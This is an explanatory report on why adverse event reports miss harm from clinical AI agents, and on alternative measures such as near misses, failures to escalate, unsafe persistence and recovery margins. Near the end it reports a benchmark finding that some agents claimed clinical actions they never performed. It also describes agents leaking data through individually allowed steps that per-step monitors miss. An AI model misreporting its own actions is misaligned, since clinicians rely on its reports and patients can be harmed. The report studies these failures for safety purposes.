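# Measuring the safety of clinical AI beyond adverse event reports: near misses, failures to escalate, outdated recommendations and handoff breakdowns

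## Adverse event reports and AI systems that follow patients over time

Hospitals learn about harm caused by medical care mainly through incident reports, which staff file after something has gone wrong. Some of the newer artificial intelligence (AI) systems in hospitals follow a patient for weeks or months, checking test results as they arrive, sending reminders and drafting letters to specialists. Such a system can harm a patient without any single event that a nurse or doctor would recognise and report. Researchers have therefore proposed also counting errors that someone caught in time, cases that should have reached a human but did not, advice that continued after the facts behind it had changed, and failures in passing a case between the system and a clinician.

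### Adverse events, near misses and incident reports

An adverse event is harm to a patient that results from care, or from the absence of care, rather than from the illness itself, whether or not anyone made a mistake. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a patient who had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The examination was justified and the doctors performed it properly, but it probably caused the stroke, so the stroke counts as an adverse event. In another of the primer's cases, a doctor examined only part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing, and reassured him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, after the man had lost 14 kilograms, a hospital found colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The harm resulted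 from what the doctor failed to do over almost two years, and no single day stands out as the date of the event.

Some harm is unavoidable but could have been milder. In the primer's example, a patient with newly diagnosed heart failure goes home with a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) and a cardiology appointment in four weeks, but no plan for a blood test before then. Ten days later the patient is in the emergency department with acute kidney injury and critically low potassium. A test within the first week could have limited the damage.

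*Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), guidance from the World Health Organization, reserves "adverse event" for preventable harm and calls unpreventable harm an adverse reaction. The wider meaning, which covers both, is easier to apply because reviewers who read the same chart may disagree about whether the harm was preventable, and more harm becomes preventable as treatment improves.

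A near miss is an error or unsafe condition that could have harmed a patient but did not, because of chance or because someone caught it. In AHRQ PSNet's example, a nurse gives a man's pills to the other patient in the room, who sees that they are not his and alerts her. WHO uses a narrower definition, in which a near miss is an incident that did not reach the patient. If someone connects the wrong unit of blood but staff detect the error before the transfusion starts, WHO calls it a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident, and if the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. The broader definition also counts the compatible transfusion as a near miss, so two hospitals using different definitions can report different numbers of near misses for the same incidents.

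"Patient safety event" is an umbrella term, commonly defined as any process, action or omission that harms a patient or could do so (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Duke University white paper, 2026). The Common Formats, AHRQ's standard reporting definitions, also cover unsafe conditions, which are circumstances that make an event more likely. In principle, a nurse could report an AI system whose alarm limit was too high before it had affected anyone.

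### The path of a report

Incident reports usually come from someone who was present. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) classifies voluntary reporting as passive surveillance because the hospital waits for a nurse, pharmacist or doctor to report an event instead of searching charts or observing staff.

Before anyone can report the heart-failure patient's kidney injury as an adverse event, an emergency doctor must notice it, suspect that care contributed to it, and connect it with a discharge plan that somebody else wrote ten days earlier. The doctor may not suspect the care, because heart failure alone can injure the kidneys. Even a doctor who makes the connection may not report it, since physicians generally do not use reporting systems, according to AHRQ PSNet.

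When a report arrives, hospital staff review it and decide whether to investigate. WHO warns that a report seldom establishes the cause, because its contents are often a matter of local opinion. To find out more, investigators conduct interviews and reconstruct the sequence of events, repeatedly asking why each step occurred. This method is called root cause analysis. The volume of reports makes this difficult. One large hospital in the English Midlands collects 30,000 a year.

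Joyce and colleagues describe health systems that send every adverse event report that may involve AI to AI governance staff, or to an AI expert who works within the patient safety workflow. This depends on the person filing the report knowing that the software was involved. Staff do not always know which of their tools contain AI, and patients rarely see the tools. An update may also have changed the tool between the event and the inquiry.

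The final step is a report to a regulator, an outside safety organisation or the manufacturer. Rules require one for only some events, and hospitals often don't file one even then. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals failed to record half of the harm events among inpatients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. It also found that of 94 events hospitals did record, 15 called for an outside report and only five of those got one.

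### One answer, or months of care

A scan-reading tool takes an image and returns a finding, such as a suspicious shadow on a lung, and a radiologist agrees or disagrees with it. The tool plays no part in the patient's care after that. If the finding was wrong, an investigator can later compare it with the image and the eventual diagnosis.

A clinical AI agent works on a care task over several steps or contacts, using tools, messages or records. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and defined agents by the design of the whole system rather than the model inside it. A system qualifies if it works in loops where one result shapes the next step, uses outside tools or databases, keeps a memory of the task, or coordinates several modules. A general-purpose language model that is simply asked a medical question does not qualify.

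An agent could meet that test and finish its work in a minute. For safety reporting, how long the agent follows a patient matters more. The clearest account of this is in kidney medicine, where *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) distinguishes agents from prediction tools partly by "temporal continuity", meaning that the agent keeps an up-to-date picture of the patient between visits.

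One argument for AI agents that follow patients over time rests on illnesses such as chronic kidney disease, which affects an estimated 10–13% of adults worldwide and lasts for years. Doctors largely know how to manage it, but it is hard to reliably order the right tests on time and start, adjust and stop the right drugs. An agent for this work would track kidney function, protein in the urine, blood pressure and current drugs. It would flag missing tests, alert the clinic when a patient became eligible for a treatment, help coordinate referrals and reassess when new results came in.

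Thongprayoon and colleagues would sort these actions by risk. The agent could monitor results, spot missing tests and draft documents on its own. A clinician would have to confirm a proposed change of medication or a recommendation to consult a kidney specialist. Clinicians alone would make decisions such as starting drugs that suppress the immune system, or changing a dialysis prescription in ways that affect blood pressure and circulation.

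Even an agent with such narrow permissions can fail in ways that a scan reader cannot. A decision about a transplant patient's drugs may depend on something that happened months earlier, and if the agent does not retrieve that part of the record, its advice can miss a reason against the treatment. Patients who rarely have blood tests may look stable simply because no bad results arrive, and the agent may then be slow to flag their cases. A reviewer would see no error on the screen in that situation and would have to look for a message that the agent never sent.

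### What hospitals use in late 2026

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practice. HealthLeaders (2026) reported an average of 2.3 uses per physician, up from 1.1 three years earlier. The most common use, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, is summarising medical research and standards of care. Among health systems, the most common use is clinical note-taking, which 68% have adopted, according to the survey reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

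Agents are much less common. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 19% of respondents said their organisations had implemented agentic AI, and another 51% reported proofs of concept. The respondents included insurers and health technology firms, and technology and services firms were furthest ahead in adoption, so the share of hospitals with a working agent at the bedside could be well below 19%.

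Systems called agents also tend to be less independent than the name suggests. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. The successes the interviewees described were in documentation, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' prior approval, where mistakes seemed least likely to hurt anyone. One interviewee described an assistant used closer to treatment, for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. It cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Administrative work also carries risk. Another interviewee warned that AI-written histories would severely affect lives if large enough numbers of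 them went into permanent records without human review.

By July 2026, Utah had become the first US state to let an AI chatbot, Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor. This is an exception to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. Their twenty interviews also cannot establish that conclusion for a whole country. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials had waived the laws that prevented the renewals, and the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted. Renewing a prescription repeats an earlier medical decision, so it is safe only while the reasons for that decision still hold.

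Work elsewhere is still exploratory. In November 2026 Great Ormond Street Hospital in London launched a programme to investigate how to introduce agents safely into hospital workflows, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026). In the same month Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found that the evidence still consisted largely of technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Hospitals therefore have time to choose their safety measures before agents become common, but little experience to guide the choice.

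### The nephrology review and its four measures

Thongprayoon and colleagues begin their proposal by criticizing the usual measure of medical AI, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An agent could score close to 1 and still do no good if its warnings came too late or nobody acted on them, while an agent with a middling score could help many patients by making sure that tests and reviews took place.

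They would therefore judge agents mainly on what happens in the clinic, measuring process performance, safety, human oversight, equity between groups of patients, and sustainability (stable performance as practice changes). Two process measures matter most to them. Time-to-action is the time between recognising a warning sign and responding suitably, for instance from a worrying run of results for creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) to a specialist's review. Clinician overrides are cases where a human rejects or changes what the agent proposed. Frequent overrides may indicate poor prioritisation or too much autonomy. Very rare overrides may mean that the agent is too cautious to be useful, but they could also mean that busy clinicians approve its drafts unread.

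In the review's kidney injury example, time-to-action is measured from when the algorithm recognises the problem, so the average excludes any warning sign the agent misses altogether. A hospital could therefore report excellent response times without counting its worst cases. This is a good reason to measure safety separately. The review calls for safety evaluation to go beyond adverse event reports and include near misses, failures to escalate, the persistence of outdated recommendations, and breakdowns in the handoff between human and machine.

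In this scheme, clinical outcomes such as hospital admissions or the rate at which kidney function declines are used for confirmation. They take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the agent. Thongprayoon and colleagues also argue that a lack of short-term difference in outcomes should not count as failure if processes have clearly improved. This keeps a useful agent from being judged too early, but it would equally protect an agent that sped up the clinic without making any patient healthier, unless someone first showed that the process measures track harm.

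The review does not show this, because it is a conceptual work that draws on selected literature and presents no new data. It acknowledges that pilots and prospective trials of such agents are scarce. It also sets no threshold or time limit for any of the four measures. The table describes each measure in plain terms, with invented examples from kidney care.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
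| Near miss | An error or unsafe condition could have harmed a patient but did not, because someone caught it or by chance. | The agent drafts an order for a drug that the patient's kidneys can no longer clear, and a pharmacist deletes it. |
| Failure to escalate | A case met a stated condition for human attention but did not reach a person able to act within the time required. | A dangerous potassium result arrives on Friday evening, and the agent's message sits in an unattended inbox until Monday. |
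| Unsafe persistence | The system continues or repeats a recommendation after new information should have led it to revise the advice. | The agent keeps prompting a higher dose after a blood test shows that kidney function has fallen. |
| Handoff breakdown | A task, its relevant history or responsibility for it gets lost between machine and person, in either direction. | A doctor opens the agent's referral and assumes that the agent will book the repeat test, while the agent has closed the task. |

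The wording of the list varies within the review in ways that affect what a hospital would count. One passage refers to near-miss events and another to near-miss detection. A hospital would want few near misses and a high rate of detecting them, and a rising count alone could mean either that care had become more dangerous or that staff had started to look harder. The general scheme also lists "inappropriate recommendations or actions" where the passage on safety lists outdated recommendations that persist. A reviewer can judge whether advice is inappropriate on the day it appears. But advice to raise a dose may pass that check in January and be dangerous by April, and a reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the advice with the April blood test.

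## Why adverse event reports miss much of the harm

Harm from an AI agent, like the heart-failure patient's kidney injury, reaches the hospital's reporting system only if somebody recognises that care caused it and files a report. Somebody also has to suspect the agent, even if a different clinician acted on its prompts weeks earlier. If any of these steps fails, the hospital can't tell that a report is missing.

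A harm is reported only if staff recognise it, connect it with the AI and file a report. The chance of a report is the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the previous ones have. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent contributes to harm in 100 patients and each step succeeds half the time. Staff recognise 50 of the harms, connect 25 with the agent and file about 12 reports. If the hospital persuaded staff to file every time, the total would rise only to 25, because staff would still not have recognised the other 75 harms or connected them with the agent. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, 27 of the 100 harms would go unreported.

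Studies of hospital care in general have measured how often harm is recognized and reported. The evidence on connecting harm with AI is more limited and comes mostly from reports on medical devices.

### Recognition and filing in hospitals

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals record, starting both times from patients' charts instead of the reports. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), nurses and medical coders screened the records of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Physicians then examined 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 harm events. The 2025 study used 299 events that a record review had found among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. In both studies, HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event.

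| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm events with a response from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capturing an event | A record in an incident reporting system | A record in an incident reporting system or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
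| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The fall in missed events from 86% to 49% may overstate the improvement. In the later study, HHS OIG could not establish whether hospitals had captured another 16% of the events, so the share known to have been captured rose from 14% to 35%. HHS OIG had also asked a broader question. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Some of the improvement may have come from hospitals searching for harm rather than staff reporting more of it. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, still estimates that hospitals miss over 85% of harm.

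The reasons staff gave for the missed events suggest that they mainly failed to recognize them as harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, explaining them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. In roughly one case in six, the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. In 4%, the harm appeared after the patient had gone home. Staff said their systems should have captured the event in only 8% of cases.

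Failure to file reports played a larger part in the earlier study. Hospital administrators said that staff had not reported 62% of all events because they didn't see them as reportable. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported all of that 25%, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%, which would still have left most of the harm unreported.

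In 2008, staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections and urinary retention. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it. A catheter infection develops over days and is common enough to seem like part of a hospital stay. Staff also tended to think reports were for mistakes, and the lack of a perceptible error was among the most common reasons administrators gave for events going unreported. Some administrators worried that under-reporting pushed money towards preventing sudden, visible events and away from preventing those that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

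Harm from an agent that follows a patient for months will usually look more like the clot than the fall. In chronic kidney disease, a decline hastened by a missed drug adjustment may look just like one that would have happened anyway. Staff described this difficulty in a fifth of the missed events. Some harm of this kind may even occur without a faulty step that anyone could notice.

Incident reporting also misses many of the worst cases. In the 2012 report, staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported ones included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The 2025 study found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. Some injuries go unreported even though staff very likely recognised them as harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an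 overview of its work on the subject, lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay among residents on Medicare.

### Narrow definitions

Many of these losses result from how hospitals and regulators define harm. Several hospitals in the 2025 study required a report only if the patient suffered serious injury or died. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* quotes the inspector general's warning that an event reportable at one hospital may not be reportable at another, which makes it hard to measure harm across hospitals. None of the 34 hospitals HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 report kept a list of events that staff had to report. Administrators said they wanted to hear about every instance of harm, but when HHS OIG asked about particular events, they conceded staff might well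 be confused.

Definitions can also keep hospitals from reporting events to their states. One hospital did not report a *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals) because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Two of the events that hospitals had captured but failed to report to their states contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not later confirm whether anyone had reported the event.

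Reporting criteria can also exclude most cases of a serious problem even when everyone applies them correctly. *Only 13% of hospital-onset sepsis meets HAI reporting criteria* (Taylor, 2026) describes a study of patients who developed sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital. Only 13% of the cases met the criteria for reporting a healthcare-associated infection. A reporting rule for AI could also exclude most cases of harm if it covered only malfunctions, or only injuries that follow directly from one wrong output.

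In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies align their definitions and create a common taxonomy of patient harm. Both agencies involved agreed, and AHRQ's next update on the work is due in February 2027.

The inspector general's figures have limits. Hospitals answered the later survey in 2023 about patients discharged in 2018, and some records may have gone missing in between, which would make reporting look less complete than it was. Reviewers could count only harm that left traces in the chart, which would make reporting look more complete than it was. If nobody referred a patient to a specialist, the record may look unremarkable, and neither the hospital nor the reviewers would count the harm. Most importantly for this subject, the figures cover bleeding, infections and surgical complications, which clinicians have long known about, rather than harm involving AI. Staff might report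 harm from a new AI tool more readily because they distrust it, but only if they knew it was involved.

### Connecting the harm with the AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. For manufacturers, these include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants.

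*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 823 AI devices and 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the reports. Neither resembles an agent that manages a patient's care, so the dataset offers little direct evidence about such agents.

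The reports show how hard attribution is, even for simpler products. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both people were using the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not involved. Many of the monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as inserting an expired cartridge of test strips. The database has a single category for deaths that occurred while a person was using a device, deaths caused by the device, and deaths caused by its AI component.

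Another case involved HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result in January 2019, later developed serious chest pain, and needed an urgent procedure after a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" the wrong label for the report. That is debatable, because the service combined software with human work, and the harm to the patient was the same whichever part had failed. The case also shows how much an attribution can depend on an investigation, which in this case the manufacturer conducted.

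Outsiders often cannot check such a conclusion because the reports are incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with about 13%. Manufacturers sometimes had little more information because users did not answer their questions.

Somebody attributed each of these cases to an AI tool, rightly or wrongly. The database cannot show how often a doctor treated a patient harmed by an AI tool without suspecting the tool, so filed reports cannot supply the second probability in the three-step calculation. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list failure to recognise the device's involvement among the established reasons for under-reporting, along with not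 knowing how to report and a general culture of not reporting. Their paper is a plan for a review of American, British and Australian data, so their expectation that indirect harm would be especially under-reported is an informed guess. Finding the relevant reports also takes work. Australia's database had no search term for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and sort through the results by hand.

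In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that deviations related to use were the most common trigger for recalls. If problems tend to arise in the interaction between the tool and the person using it, a report that covers only device malfunctions will often miss them.

### Problems that nobody would think to report

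Staff cannot recognise some failures from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This need not be an error, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. A doctor who saw two or three of those patients would have had no reason to report anything, because someone has to compare the 100 results to see the problem.

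The same is true if a tool works well on average but poorly for one group of patients, or if its accuracy declines as the patients change. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, with checks on whether similar patients receive similar outputs. This would shift part of the work from clinicians to manufacturers, who have the data to make the comparison.

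A tool can also fail by being useless. In another of their examples, doctors in a triage unit begin to ignore decision software because it does not help them. They are unlikely to report a malfunction, because the software still runs and being unhelpful is not normally a reportable problem. Without a report, the manufacturer does not learn of the problem and cannot pass it on. If the software later produces a correct and urgent warning, the doctors may ignore that too, and a report on the patient's deterioration might not mention the software.

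Clinical studies could detect this by recording how often clinicians follow or reject a tool's advice, but so far they rarely do. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or with older, non-AI systems. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance. The safety information they reported was mostly about technical malfunctions or patient-reported side effects. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. A clinic that adopts one of these tools therefore has little idea which harms to look for, and the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

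### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete set of reports would not show how risky a tool is without the number of patients exposed to it. The expected number of reports is the number of patients exposed, multiplied by the rate of harm, multiplied by the probability that someone reports a harm. The hospital sees only the number of reports, so it cannot tell which of these three factors caused a change.

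In another invented example, an agent follows 1,000 patients and harms 20 of them in a year. Staff report one harm in eight, so the hospital receives two or three reports. The next year the hospital fixes a fault in the agent, which halves the harm to 10 cases, and trains its staff, who now report half of them. The hospital receives five reports. A manager who judged the agent by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had become less safe. Ten of the 34 administrators interviewed for the 2012 report described this difficulty with their own data.

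Comparisons between products have the same problem. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products with the most reports are the worst, since their manufacturers may be the most diligent. Very low counts are just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices and found 489 reports, all about just 36 of them. The other 655 may have been safe, rarely used, or used by people who did not report problems. The manufacturers' own documents don't show which explanation is right, because they include no safety assessment results for 496 of the 691 devices.

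### The case for keeping reports

Adverse event reports are still useful. Woodward (2026), in *Myths related to incident reporting*, argues that they can only ever be brief triggers for further inquiry. They indicate where a system fails, but not how safe it is. She also points out that they favour what is easy to report, so a national body that sets its priorities by the number of reports may neglect dangers that few people report. On this view, it is a mistake to treat reports as a measurement of safety, but a hospital that stopped collecting them would lose information that its other methods do not provide.

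Adverse event reports can reveal rare events that a chart review would probably miss. A review of 770 charts, the size of the inspector general's sample, would have less than a 1% chance of including something that happens to one patient in 100,000, whereas a report needs only one person to notice the event. Even when most harms go unreported, reports can show a hospital that a problem exists, though they give it almost no idea how common the problem is. If each harm has a one-in-eight chance of producing a report, as in the first invented example, ten similar and independent harms have a 74% chance of producing at least one, and twenty have a 93% chance. This doesn't apply to harms that staff never recognise, which will go unreported however often they happen.

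Reports also contain information that electronic logs lack. The administrators in the 2012 report valued staff accounts most for their detail about the patient, the circumstances and the breakdowns that may have contributed. A log can show that an agent sent a warning at 16:50 and that someone opened it at 16:52, but not that the nurse who opened it was covering for a colleague and thought it was a duplicate. Only the nurse can explain that, though investigators will still need to check the explanation.

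Hospitals investigated a smaller share of captured events in the later study, but a larger share of those investigations led to changes (11 of 17, compared with 5 of 28 in the earlier study). The numbers are small, and the two studies counted changes slightly differently. Still, the results suggest that hospitals could gain as much from following up the reports they already have as from collecting more. In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI also extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

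Adverse event reports on AI devices have already given outsiders something to investigate. The news article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* drew attention to a navigation system for sinus operations, to which a unit of Johnson & Johnson added machine learning in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reports that arrived after the change give an investigator particular operations to examine, but they cannot by themselves show that AI caused an injury, particularly without figures on how many operations surgeons performed with each version.

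The FDA database also contains two reports about a platform that lets clinicians monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. In both cases, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither patient was severely harmed, and the platform would rank near the bottom by number of reports, but these were failures to escalate that someone noticed and reported through the ordinary channel. Two reports can't show how many other alerts were not delivered, though they give a hospital that uses the platform a good reason to search its own records for them.

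## Harm that builds up from acceptable steps

Someone could report the undelivered heart alerts because they failed at a particular moment. Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* that an AI agent can endanger a patient without any such moment, through a series of actions that a clinician would defend individually. No single action looks wrong enough to report, and the actions may be weeks old by the time the patient is hurt.

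### A postponed blood test

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Its effect varies with diet, illness and other drugs, so patients have regular blood tests to measure how slowly their blood clots. The result is called the international normalised ratio (INR), and the usual target is between 2 and 3.

In Liu and Liu's invented example, a patient taking warfarin after a clot in a vein has had a stable INR. A test falls due while the patient is travelling. An AI agent, working under a protocol that clinicians have approved, briefly postpones the test. It continues the authorised dose because no new result justifies a change. It correctly reports that the last INR was in range, then closes the outreach task because it has contacted the patient.

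The patient still needs the test, but there may be nobody left to make sure it happens. The closed task may have been the only reminder. The clinic may assume the agent is still tracking the test, while the patient, who heard that the last result was fine, sees no urgency.

Now suppose the patient catches a stomach infection on the trip and takes antibiotics. Illness and some antibiotics can change warfarin's effect, and *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy* (Witt, Clark and colleagues, 2016) advises more frequent testing in both situations. Without a test, the INR could rise for weeks before anyone found out. If the patient then bled, the emergency doctor might see only a known complication of warfarin and file no report. Even a doctor who suspected the agent would struggle to say which of its actions was the mistake.

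The reassurance about the last result is the weakest of the four steps. The medication safety organisation ISMP Canada (2013) describes a stroke patient whose INR was 2.95 on admission to a rehabilitation facility. Staff planned the next test for three days later but did it a day late, when the INR was over 5. The patient had a brain bleed that caused significant lasting impairment. This patient had only just started warfarin, and the INR is least predictable at that stage. Witt and colleagues accept gaps of up to 12 weeks between tests for patients who have been consistently stable after the first three months, so a short postponement can be reasonable for them.

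### Whether every step was really acceptable

A sceptic could argue that closing the task was just an error. Liu and Liu partly concede this by calling the steps defensible only if the patient qualified for a postponement and monitoring continued. Whether a reviewer counts a step as an error depends on how much of the history they consider.

*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on AI agents outside medicine, defines the problem as a sequence of actions that are each safe in their immediate context but together break a safety rule. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains passwords and then sends an email. Both actions are allowed, but together they leak data. A monitor that took the document into account could have judged the email unsafe, so the argument is strongest as a criticism of checks that examine one step at a time. It does not show that every step would still look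 acceptable to someone who knew the full history.

Reviewing the full history is hard. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for detecting danger in long agent tasks, is based on the observation that warning signs may be rare among many harmless steps, have consequences only much later, or matter only in combination. The warfarin case is also hard to monitor because the patient's risk grows after the agent has stopped acting, so a monitor that checks only the agent's actions has nothing to examine on the day the test becomes overdue.

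Liu and Liu use three dimensions to describe how exposed a patient is to this kind of failure:

- Temporal extension is how long the consequences of the agent's actions remain unresolved. In the example, it lasts until someone has tested the patient and dealt with the result.
- Action depth is the number of consequential actions the agent has taken since a clinician last reassessed the case or renewed the agent's authority.
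- Causal coupling is the extent to which earlier actions change the information, options or patient's condition on which later decisions depend.

A patient can be highly exposed even if the agent has done very little. If an agent writes one misleading summary into the medical record, doctors and other agents may rely on it for years. Causal coupling would then be strong even though action depth is only one.

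### Recoverability and recovery margin

Liu and Liu consider it insufficient to limit an agent to actions that it can undo, as software designers often do. They distinguish reversibility, meaning that someone can undo an action, from recoverability. A patient's care is recoverable if the people and systems involved can still recognise that continuing is unsafe, stop the agent, reconstruct what has happened, and redirect the care to an acceptable course in time.

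Being able to undo a step is different from being able to prevent the harm it could cause. Nobody can take back a warfarin tablet that a patient has swallowed, but if a test the next day shows a high INR, a clinician can withhold further doses or give vitamin K. A clinician can reopen a closed task with one click, but if the task was the only reminder, nobody has a reason to reopen it, and the chance to correct the dose may pass.

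Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for correction the "recovery margin". They divide it into three parts and suggest indicators of each part for warfarin.

| Part of the margin | Meaning | Suggested indicators for warfarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological reserve | The patient's condition and the time left for treatment still allow an effective correction. | Latest INR and its trend, symptoms of bleeding or clotting, changes in health |
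| Operational reserve | Staff can monitor, review, contact and treat the patient in time. | Time until the test deadline, time needed to obtain and review a result, whether the patient can be reached, whether a reviewer is available |
| Epistemic reserve | There is enough reliable information to recognise a problem and decide what to do. | Age of the last INR, completeness of the medication list, source of the dose instructions, confirmation that the result belongs to this patient |

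Liu and Liu advise against combining these parts into one score, because a good value in one could hide a dangerous deficit in another. A patient who feels well and answers the phone may still have gone months without an INR measurement. They treat a missing INR as uncertainty, not as evidence that the patient is safe.

The margin is meant to determine how much the agent may do. Suppose a clinic sets day 84 after the last INR as the final deadline for the next test, and needs up to seven days to reach the patient, obtain a result and review it. If nobody has confirmed the test by day 77, software separate from the agent would restrict the agent's permissions. The agent could still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations, but it could not postpone the test again or change the dose. A clinician would have to take over the case and later decide whether to restore the agent's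 authority. The patient would keep taking warfarin unless a clinician decided otherwise. These numbers are invented. Liu and Liu do not set any, and say that clinicians would need to choose the thresholds and researchers would need to test them.

### The ledger of open obligations

Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations to keep the overdue test from disappearing when the task is closed. Each entry records a required action, its deadline and the person or service accountable for it. An entry closes only when someone verifies that the action is complete, or when an authorised person cancels it and records the clinical reason. Passing the obligation to someone else does not close the entry, and the original owner remains accountable until the new owner accepts it.

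In the warfarin case, the agent could still close its outreach task, but the entry for the INR test would stay open. It would close only once there was a result matching the patient and the planned test, a clinician's review was documented, and any follow-up was completed or assigned to a named owner. If the review led to another test, that test would get its own entry. The ledger would remain in place if the software were updated or the agent replaced.

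Liu and Liu would not let the agent close entries on its own. Results from simulated tests support this caution. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents that talk to patients, found that some agents claimed to have taken clinical actions without making the required tool calls. Such an agent could report that it had booked a test when it had not. Agents may also lose or misapply information about a patient. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), the agent memory system Letta answered 27 of 87 safety-critical questions incorrectly. That evaluation covered one system and five sample patients, so it gives no general error rate, but a clinic would not want its only record of an overdue test to depend on such a system.

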